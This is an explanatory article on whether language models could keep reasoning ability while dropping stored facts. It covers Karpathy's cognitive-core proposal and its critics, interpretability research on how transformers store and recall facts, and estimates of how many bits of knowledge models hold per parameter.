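# Whether Reasoning Can Be Separated from Factual Knowledge in Language Models

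## What it would mean to keep reasoning and drop facts

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts in small steps, and the largest models have a trillion or more of them. A model uses the same parameters to give the capital of France, retell the plot of a television series and work through a mathematical proof. Researchers don't yet know whether a model could lose facts like the capital and the plot and still work through the proof. A model that reasoned well and stored few facts would be smaller and cheaper to run, and it could look up whatever it lacked. But such a model may be impossible to build if reasoning depends too closely on stored facts.

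### The cognitive core

The best-known version of the proposal comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI. On 27 June 2025, he wrote of a race to build a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that sacrifices as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for capability. Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025) summarises the purpose as personal computing. The model would run continuously and by default on every personal computer, and work with the applications already there.

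The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* (26 July 2025) that storing facts in a model's weights wastes computation. To find the most important email in an inbox, a model multiplies through every weight, including those that store the order of the kings of England. If an email concerns those kings, a short summary from a search engine would supply the facts with several orders of magnitude less computation. A phone cannot hold a large model in memory, and Goedecke roughly estimates that it would spend about half a minute moving weights in and out for each fragment of a word.

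Karpathy's other reason is more contentious. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that training on internet text does two unrelated things: it fills a model with knowledge, and it builds the small internal algorithms that make the model intelligent. He argued that the knowledge gets in the way, because models rely on it and then do badly on tasks that the internet doesn't cover. People, he said, memorise poorly and so have to look for patterns, whereas a language model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice. He also gave an example from writing nanochat, a compact program for building a chatbot. He had written a custom routine to synchronise eight processors, and coding agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one.

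Neither is an experiment, and the nanochat episode has another possible explanation. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it reasonable for a model to expect the standard routine, since almost nobody writes their own. In his view, the problem was that instructions could not override that expectation. If he is right, an agent with the same memories that followed instructions more reliably would have done fine.

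Karpathy guessed that in twenty years a model with a billion parameters could hold a very productive conversation, looking up facts when it had to. He thought present models are so large because a random page of their pretraining data is mostly junk, and compressing it means memorizing it. Existing models would have to help clean the data, a process Karpathy had sketched in a July 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. He argued that models have to grow before they can shrink, because demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the text people write, and each generation of models has to rewrite that text to train the next. Karpathy told Patel that the final model should still keep a basic curriculum and drop the obscure facts, since a model that looked everything up could not think in its head.

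Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar machine in 2025 as a way to fit a model to its user. In the talk transcribed as Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), his ideal was a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context (a token is a word or a piece of one). Every conversation, book and email from a person's life would go into that context, and the model's weights would never change. Windows Central's *In Sam Altman's world, the perfect AI* (2025) reported another version, with superhuman reasoning and access to every imaginable tool. Altman presented both as ideals that OpenAI was not about to ship. Both versions require only that stored knowledge be unnecessary, whereas Karpathy claims that it does harm.

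The essay *A Technique of Pure Reason* proposed the same idea a few weeks before Karpathy's post and added a safety argument. If a model depends on outside sources for its facts, a human overseer can read what it retrieves and see roughly what it is reasoning about. The essay suggests that these retrievals would be harder to fake than written reasoning, because the model needs the retrieved information to do the task.

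### Three objections

Goedecke liked the idea but doubted that it would work. His main worry was that people learn a reasoning technique from concrete examples and only later apply it generally. Those examples may be "load-bearing", so that removing all knowledge of them would remove the technique too. Mowshowitz raised a broader objection. He predicted that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong because knowledge and varied context are integral to thinking. He wrote that an equally clever person who knew far less would be "kind of dumb" in practice.

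These critics disagree with Karpathy less than they seem to. Mowshowitz accepts that many tasks need only a minimum viable knowledge base, and Karpathy wants to keep a basic curriculum. All of them expect a useful model to store some knowledge. They disagree about how much can be removed before reasoning suffers, which is an empirical question.

Goedecke's next objection is that good reasoning may need broad abstractions, which may need many parameters. He cites interpretability research from the AI company Anthropic, in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a larger one also had recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet". Chandra, in *Does Reasoning Require Scale?*, gives some evidence against this objection. MobileLLM-R1, a model with 950 million parameters, scored 15.5% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, while two larger general-purpose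 models scored below 1%. Chandra concedes that the comparison is not quite fair, since only MobileLLM-R1 had special training for reasoning. The result does show that the larger models did not fail for lack of parameters. It does not rule out a minimum size for good reasoning, and 15.5% is far below what large models can achieve.

Lastly, Goedecke suspected that people will always want the bigger model. He recalled people saying, in the days of GPT-3.5, that having that model on a phone would be transformative. Small models have since overtaken GPT-3.5 but mostly remain toys, because the large ones improved as well. By contrast, Raffel argues in *When will language models be good enough?* that nobody needs a model that can settle open conjectures in mathematics to get a taco recipe, and that recent open models that run on consumer hardware already make useful coding agents. Both arguments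 are about demand. Even if reasoning and facts were perfectly separable, people could still prefer a model that has both.

### What counts as a fact, and what counts as reasoning

Much of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. Factual knowledge here means specific associations that nobody could derive from other things they know. Reasoning means reaching an answer by combining information in several steps, whether the information is given or recalled. Procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to do something, such as solving a linear equation, falls between the two. A model has to learn and retain a procedure, just as it does a fact, but the procedure applies to any number of new cases. Three examples show which cases are easy to classify and which are harder.

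The founding year of the Royal Society, 1660, is a clear example of purely factual knowledge. A model cannot work it out by reasoning, so it must have the date stored, look it up, or guess.

Suppose that in an invented language "kelu mar" means "the dog sleeps", "keluta mar" means "the dogs sleep" and "sino mar" means "the cat sleeps". "The cats sleep" is then "sinota mar", an answer that follows from the examples and that no one could have memorised. Contestants at linguistics olympiads solve much harder puzzles of this kind, usually in real but little-known languages. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses them to test language models because the solver can infer every rule from a few examples, without outside knowledge of the language. A model may still have seen the language or the puzzle in training, so a variant called LingOly-TOO removes that advantage by altering how the words are written.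 Even then, the task is not quite pure reasoning, because the solver must understand English and have the idea of a plural.

People disagree about whether the multiplication table counts as factual knowledge. By the definition above, 7 × 8 = 56 is not a fact, because anyone who can add can work it out. Yet most adults recall it without adding anything, and a language model may well do the same. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025), which argues for disentangling knowledge from reasoning, grants that an agent facing the same task repeatedly may do better to store the result than to reason it out each time. Whether 56 is knowledge or reasoning then depends on how a particular model arrives at it, which can't be determined from the answer alone. If deleting facts from a model also removes the multiplication table, the model will fail at long division, and observers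 will disagree about whether it lost knowledge or reasoning ability.

### The parts of a language model

A model reads and writes text as tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of similar blocks, each with two main parts. The attention layer moves information between positions in the text, so that the model can link a pronoun to the name it refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately, and researchers have traced much factual recall to it. Both layers are made of parameters. According to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*, a parameter is a single number, typically 16 or 32 bits long, that starts out random and changes as training compares the model's predictions with real text.

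A language model picks up most of its facts in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then adjusts the model, partly through imitation of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. Reinforcement learning has especially improved chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and can use each step as input for later ones.

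That text sits in the context window, along with the user's question and any documents supplied. Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the contents of the context window to working memory. A model asked about a book will often be roughly right, but it does much better when the relevant chapter is in the context window.

Engineers can make a model smaller or reduce the computation it needs in several ways. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can learn from the probabilities the large one assigns to all possible next tokens, which, as Goedecke notes, carry far more information than the single token that came next. The large model can also write a clean set of training texts for the small one, as Quanta Magazine describes. Pruning deletes parameters or whole components from a trained model.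 A mixture of experts has many parallel sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each token, which saves computation but not storage, since all the experts must be kept.

### Four senses of "separable"

People who say that reasoning and facts can or cannot be separated may mean any of four things:

1. Scores on the two can move independently. Some change to a model lowers its recall of facts and leaves its reasoning where it was.
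2. Different parameters carry them, so that an engineer could in principle delete one set and keep the other.
3. Models learn them from different data, so that a developer could choose texts that teach one without the other.
4. Facts can come from outside at the moment of use, through a document, a search engine or a database.

Evidence for one of these should not be taken as evidence for the rest, though it often is. Suppose a developer trains a model further on algebra, and its algebra improves while its recall of founding years stays the same. One score has changed without the other, but the same weights may still carry both abilities. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) describes this as the usual state of affairs, with general reasoning and specific facts superposed in shared MLP weights. Removing the founding years could then damage the algebra. Memories may not even be localisable in the weights,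 which *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, lists as an open question.

Separate parameters also do not guarantee independent scores. Even if a model stored facts in their own parameters, removing them could still make its reasoning collapse, because reasoning often requires a fact at an intermediate step.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on how two models answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. Individual documents had much less influence on the reasoning than on the factual answers. This is good evidence that models draw on their training texts differently for the two kinds of question. It does not establish that what they learn is stored in different places, since ordinary training adjusts the same shared weights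 in response to every text. It also leaves open whether a model trained only on the texts that help with reasoning would learn to reason, because the texts left out may include Goedecke's load-bearing examples.

Supplying facts from outside is the easiest of the four to demonstrate but also the easiest to overinterpret, because a large model that answers correctly from a document still has all its stored knowledge, including the vocabulary and background needed to interpret the document. A model without that background might be unable to use the same document.

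### Why ordinary exams mix the two

The standard tests of language models were not designed to separate reasoning from factual knowledge. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that ranges from school mathematics to law and medicine. GPQA asks graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed to be hard to answer with a search engine. A GPQA chemistry question may require the solver to remember how a certain reaction goes and then make several deductions from it, so a wrong answer does not show whether recall or reasoning failed.

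Total scores don't separate reasoning from factual knowledge either. Goedecke reports that GPT-3, with probably 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, and that a Google model 58 times smaller now scores about 65%. Small models have clearly improved, but the extra 21 points could come from better reasoning or from a better choice of facts to store. In 2024, Karpathy expected that a small model trained on perfect data might lose a little on MMLU because it "won't remember all of its chemistry perfectly", so he was treating the exam as partly a memory test.

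*HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model trained on only 40 billion unique tokens. It treats the model's strong results on the mathematics sets MATH and GSM8K, alongside more modest general knowledge on MMLU, as a sign that reasoning and factual coverage can be partly separated. Mathematics problems require few facts such as founding years, but they require many procedures, and MMLU also includes mathematics. The gap between these scores is therefore only a rough measure of the gap between reasoning and factual knowledge.

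A cleaner method is to ask the model the same question twice. In a closed-book test, the model answers using only the knowledge stored in its parameters, which researchers call parametric knowledge. In an open-book test, the prompt also contains the facts the model needs. *RECKONING* (2023) defines the open-book task formally. The model receives a set of facts K and a question x, and its response is the answer in a set of possible answers Y to which it assigns the highest probability. Without K, the test is closed-book.

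Suppose a model is asked how many years older Harvard is than the Royal Society. If it fails closed-book, with only the question, but succeeds open-book, when the prompt also gives the dates 1636 and 1660, it was missing a date. If it fails both times, it has trouble with subtraction or reading. Over thousands of such paired tests, the improvement from closed-book to open-book estimates how much missing facts reduce accuracy, and the remaining errors point to reasoning.

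An open-book score partly measures the ability to ignore irrelevant facts, because performance falls considerably when they accompany the relevant ones, as *RECKONING* notes from earlier work. A model may also answer an open-book question from memory without using the supplied text. One remedy is to write rules that no model could have stored. *KOR-Bench* (2024) does this with 125 hand-written rules in five categories, each altered so that it should not appear in common training data and each followed by ten problems. Memorised facts are of little use on these problems, but learned procedures still help, because carrying out an unfamiliar rule step by step is itself a skill that a model must have learned.

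## How a language model stores and retrieves a fact

A model given "The Space Needle is in downtown" will usually continue with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model must get it from its parameters. Since 2020, researchers have used short prompts like this one to find out which parameters supply the answer. Early results suggested that each fact is stored in a specific location in the network, but later work indicates that the location is much less exact.

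### From the subject's name to the answer

A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every block then adds to that vector. If h(i, l) is the vector at position i after block l, then

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here a is the contribution of the attention layer, which can draw only on this position and earlier ones, and m is the contribution of the MLP layer. The vector is therefore a running total. The model predicts the next token from the total at the last position, after the last block.

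The name "Space Needle" comes near the start of the prompt, but "Seattle" has to emerge at the end. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how the information gets there in two older models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They describe three steps:

1. Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the last token of its name.
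2. Attention carries the relation, here "is in downtown", to the last position.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to pick one attribute out of the subject's vector and copy it to the last position.

The first step happens at the last token of the subject's name, because the model doesn't have the whole name until then. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives the example of the token "Jordan", where MLP layers first combine the parts of the name and then add associated facts, such as playing basketball. To measure this enrichment, Geva and colleagues listed the 50 words that a subject's vector pointed to most strongly and counted how many occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The words for the quarterback Joe Montana in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "retired". Switching off early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, ten at a time, cut the share of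 listed words that occurred in the Wikipedia paragraphs by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

The evidence for the other two steps comes from blocking the last position's access to certain tokens. Blocking access to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking access to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this happened at earlier layers, so the last position receives the relation first. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the contribution of at least one attention layer already had the final answer as its top word. That answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting it from many candidates.

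This is the usual route, but there are others. MLP layers at the last position produced the answer in 31.3% of prompts. Attention layers also store some facts. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel. In about 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer, the parameters of at least one head already linked the subject to the answer.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

The idea that an MLP layer could hold attributes goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. "Feed-forward layer" is another name for the MLP layer, and these layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Apart from some constant terms, the layer computes

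FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming vector, K and V are two tables of parameters, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The layer multiplies x by every key to get a coefficient, which is large when x resembles the key. It then adds up all the values, each weighted by its coefficient. One key with its value makes up one neuron, and the coefficient is the neuron's activation. In the simplest picture, a key would match the vector for "Space Needle" and its value would push the output towards "Seattle".

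The researchers examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled 160 keys and showed graduate students the 25 training passages that most strongly activated each one. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Passages for keys in the lower layers often ended with the same word, such as "press", while those for keys in the upper layers shared a topic, such as television shows.

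The results for values were weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that actually followed its key's best-matching passage in up to 3.5% of cases, which is rare but far above chance (0.0004%). A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value. Even in the original evidence, then, the memory blended many entries, and most of the patterns were phrases and topics rather than facts about named things.

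### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for particular facts in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They used BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, and 27,738 facts such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin". They raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, measured how sensitive the probability of the right answer was to the activation at each step, and added up the results to score the neuron. They kept only neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact.

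"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" found about four "knowledge neurons" per fact, though that figure depends partly on a threshold that was adjusted until the average lay between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. Facts with different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons.

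Changing the facts was harder. The researchers subtracted the old answer's vector from the neurons' values and added the new one's, which made the new answer the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. In another test, they zeroed the values of 20 neurons common to facts about birthplaces. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, doubled on birthplace prompts and rose by only 1.1% on other relations. This was an early sign that a crude deletion could affect one kind of fact much more than others. But a 29% fall in probability leaves most of it intact, so the chosen neurons could not have been the only source of the answer.

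### Causal tracing and rank-one editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a different way of finding facts, called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on each prompt three times. The first run was normal, and they saved every internal vector. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name so that the model usually lost the answer. The third repeated the noisy run but restored one saved vector, at one position and one layer. The effect of that vector is

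P(answer with noise and one vector restored) − P(answer with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name.

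They tested this by rewriting facts with a method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. ROME treats the second parameter table of one MLP layer as a memory W that turns a key into a value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first finds the key k\* that the layer produces at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while leaving its general description of the subject alone. Finally it changes the table:

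W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

As a result, W′k\* = v\*, so the old key now retrieves the new value. The matrix C measures how keys overlap in ordinary text, and including it limits changes to other stored associations.

The edits used false facts, which the model could not already have learned. The first two columns of the table give the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The third gives the percentage in which it still assigned a higher probability to the correct answer for similar subjects.

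| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. The edit did not change the field the model gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan. It affected more than one sentence, but it worked in only one direction. Editing the Space Needle's location does not change the model's answer when a prompt starts from Seattle and asks for its landmark. Changing that answer requires a second edit.

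### Tracing does not show where to edit

ROME's success seemed to confirm what tracing had found. The main objection, from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, is that Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. If a fact really is stored in one place, an edit should also work best at the layer where tracing locates that particular fact.

They checked this for 652 facts in GPT-J, editing each one at nine different layers. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

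Hase and colleagues then tried other tasks, including erasing a fact, the task where the fact's location ought to matter most. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. To explain this, they suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", and that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute.

Hase and colleagues still accept that causal tracing reveals where information about a fact appears while the model runs, including the importance of the subject's last token. Where to intervene is a separate question. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one layer shows that the layer can hold the fact, but is little evidence of where the model had stored it.

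### What later work confirmed and revised

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the general route from subject to answer. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work showing that researchers can isolate the relation at the final token and transplant it into another prompt, as the second step predicts. The same work indicates that several mechanisms contribute additively to the answer.

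Where facts are stored and recalled varies by model. *Moir* (2026) applied causal tracing to six newer models and found that recall in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B depends most on layers 2 to 8. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT-type models, but found that facts in Qwen-based models are more concentrated in attention layers. A method that removed facts only from MLP layers could therefore work on one model family but miss many of the facts stored in another.

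Even within one model, the traced layer depends on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of". Two other phrasings gave layers 12 and 20. These are only a few examples, but the location of a stored fact should not depend on how the prompt is worded.

Models may store facts redundantly. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) searched for the smallest set of layers that could still retrieve each fact. These sets were often small and skipped layers in between, and most facts had at least one other set that worked. This would help explain the results of Hase and colleagues, since no single layer has to be the right place to edit a fact.

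Facts can also be stored outside the MLP altogether. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to memorise random pairings of subjects and attributes. The facts ended up in the embeddings, the vectors that represent the subjects before any layer runs, and the MLP learned only to select the requested attribute. With suitable new embeddings, the same frozen MLP retrieved entirely new pairings. Large models probably don't rely on this alone. Geva and colleagues (2023) found that only about 4% of the top words for a subject's averaged embedding in GPT-2 XL were related to the subject, compared with nearly 50% after many layers. But the one-layer result shows that an MLP can be essential for recall without containing the facts.

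### Superposition

The phrase "the neurons that hold facts" is imprecise for another reason. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting their patterns overlap, which researchers call superposition. A feature here is anything the network represents, such as "is a city" or "plays basketball". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in a small network that squeezes n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

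h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The list x gives the strength of each feature, h is the compressed version, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes y as close to x as possible. As *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains, up to m features can each have a direction at right angles to all the others. With more than m features, some directions have to overlap.

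Suppose three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart, and b is zero. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and the network recovers the input perfectly. If the second and third are active together, the readings are −1, ½ and ½, so the network recovers both active features at half their true strength. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as the overlapping features are seldom active at once. Most facts meet that condition, since few texts mention, for example, both the Space Needle and the founding of the Royal Society.

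Superposition produces neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and researchers find such neurons in many real networks, often in the same layer as neurons with one clear meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* presents this mixture as likely to carry over to large models, but the exact geometry as much less certain. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) notes that storing one fact per neuron scales poorly and constructs MLP layers that pack facts more efficiently. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites estimates of two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. When facts share neurons, zeroing one neuron slightly weakens every fact that uses it and may not remove any.

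*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found single neurons in Qwen2.5 that correspond to particular people or things. Reversing one of them made the model much worse at retrieving facts about that entity, but its text stayed fluent and its retrieval of facts about other entities was almost unaffected. Activating the neuron at a placeholder word could recover those facts. This suggests the neuron gives access to facts stored elsewhere, so disabling it would hide them without deleting them.

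*Darkness Visible* (2026) argues that the original knowledge neurons don't store facts either. It repeated Dai and colleagues' method on 20 prompts, at one layer, and found mostly the same neurons whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, when it should have lowered it if they stored the answer. The experiment shows that a neuron can strongly influence an answer without storing it, but it doesn't establish where the facts are, because the sample is small and disabling attention heads lowered the probability by only 1.4 points.

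### Facts a model has memorised but cannot retrieve

All these experiments start with facts that a model can already produce when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied how a model becomes able to do this. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then trained them further on questions about half of the people. They then tested the models on the same kinds of question about the other half. Because the people were fictional, the models could only have learned those answers from the biographies.

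With one biography per person, the model learned the texts almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Its correct answers were mostly birth dates (33% correct), which always came directly after the name. A larger model with 682 million parameters also failed, although it had seen each person 1,350 times. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. It was 41% with rewording alone and 70% with five shuffled copies of the same sentences.

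To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each attribute from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on unvaried text, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had associated the employer with the whole preceding passage, including details such as the person's birthday and university. When the model had been trained on varied text, the classifier could identify nearly every attribute immediately after the person's name. Geva and colleagues found enriched vectors at the same position in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which had learned from web text that repeats facts in many forms.

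Adding questions to the initial training also helped. When it included questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others, even though each person had only one biography. Giving some people varied biographies also improved answers about people who had only one. The biographies are much more regular than real text, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But the experiment complicates the closed-book test, because a model that fails to give a date may still have it stored, taking up space, in a form it cannot retrieve when asked.

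### Why finding a fact is not enough to remove it

Recall depends more on some layers than on others, and disabling those layers damages it, but removing a particular fact is harder. ROME makes a model output "Paris", but this may only override the link to Seattle, which other layers could still supply. Deleting the weights that contribute most to "Seattle" could also damage any reasoning that shares them. Tracing does not measure this damage, and Meng and colleagues did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

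It may be easier to target factual recall as a whole. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed directions in the weights that matter little across training text in general, without locating any individual fact. This impaired closed-book recall and arithmetic but largely preserved open-book answering and logical reasoning.

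## How many parameters facts and reasoning need

Dropping facts would make a model much smaller only if facts take up many of its parameters. Researchers have measured how much factual information models store per parameter, with results ranging from under one bit to nearly four. They have no comparable figure for reasoning, only experiments that show which ways of enlarging a model improve its reasoning.

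### Measuring storage with invented people

To measure how many bits a model has stored per parameter, researchers need to know how much information its training data contained. Specifying one of D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits, so specifying one of 256 equally likely employers takes 8 bits. Real text is unsuitable for this measurement because nobody knows how many facts it contains or how many of them a model could guess.

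In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li solved this problem with invented biographies like those they had used to study recall. They drew each person's attributes at random. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so it took about 16 bits. The birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender together took 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. The city where someone worked added no bits because the employer determined it.

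A model can also know something partially, for example that one of two employers is probably right. The calculation therefore uses the probabilities that the model assigns. For N people and a model with P parameters,

bits per parameter = [N · log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N · log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

Here N₀ is the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The loss p₁ is the average of −ln(probability the model assigns to the right name), and p₂ is the same average for the right attributes. The bit count includes names and attributes but not the wording of the sentences. If the model is certain of the right attributes, p₂ is zero and each person's attributes count for the full log₂ S₀ = 47.6 bits. If it guesses evenly among all combinations, e^p₂ equals S₀ and the attributes count for zero bits.

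Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the maximum fell to about 1 bit per parameter. The models could also answer questions about these facts, and only those filled to their limit were noticeably less accurate.

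Architecture made little difference at 1,000 exposures. Even models with no MLP layers reached about 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can store facts. But at 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers cut capacity by more than a third. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts per layer used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet an ordinary model stored only about 1.3 times as much per parameter.

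Numerical precision mattered more. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models with 16-bit numbers and then rounded the parameters. Rounding to 8 bits barely reduced the models' capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. They used only one rounding method, and suggest that a good 4-bit model may need to be trained at the lower precision.

Another experiment bears on Karpathy's claim that present models are large because they memorise junk. Allen-Zhu and Li drew seven-eighths of the training tokens from a pool of biographies of 100 million other people, most of which the model never saw. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, it was still 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. The model learned almost nothing about the extra people, so the junk slowed its learning more than it filled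 its memory. Adding a special token to the start of each useful text reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold. If the same holds for web text, cleaner data would let a small model store more useful facts, but this would not prove that large models are full of junk.

### Why other estimates differ

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define memorisation through compression. A model has memorised a text to the extent that having the model makes the text shorter to write down. To exclude what a model could work out, they compare it with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the data:

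memorisation of x = (bits to encode x with the reference model) − (bits to encode x with both models)

Their example is a training text that gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that can multiply may produce the right digits without having seen them, so the full number shouldn't count as memorised.

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training small models, of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of random tokens, which a model can only memorise. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. As the number of strings grew, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not add capacity.

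On real text, the models first memorised individual passages. Once the data exceeded their capacity, they memorised less of each passage and predicted new text better. One theory is that a model at capacity has to share information between examples. This resembles Karpathy's argument that people look for patterns because they memorise poorly. But better prediction of new web text is not the same as better reasoning, since prediction also depends on spelling, style and common facts.

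The measurements of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter can both be correct. A model trained on biographies must also learn their wording, which Allen-Zhu and Li do not count, whereas everything in a random string is counted. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a lower value, about 0.78 bits per parameter, when small transformers memorised random labels, and describes this as the amount the models achieved, not an upper limit.

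Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted whole facts instead of bits. Their data included a commercial table of 10 million real companies, with fields such as founding date and longitude. They defined a model's capacity as the largest set of facts of which it could reproduce at least 95% exactly. Capacity grew in proportion to model size. It also grew with the number of passes through the data, E, and levelled off after about 1,000:

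C = C\* − α · exp(−βE)

C\* is the capacity after unlimited training, and α and β are fitted constants. With fewer than about 35 passes, the model could memorise almost nothing accurately.

Lu and colleagues repeated the size experiment on Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts. They estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters, excluding its embeddings, to memorise all of it in 100 passes. That is about 67 parameters per fact. They extrapolated linearly from models with at most half a billion parameters, so the estimate is only a rough guide to the scale required. It also assumes far more repetition than an obscure fact gets in ordinary pretraining.

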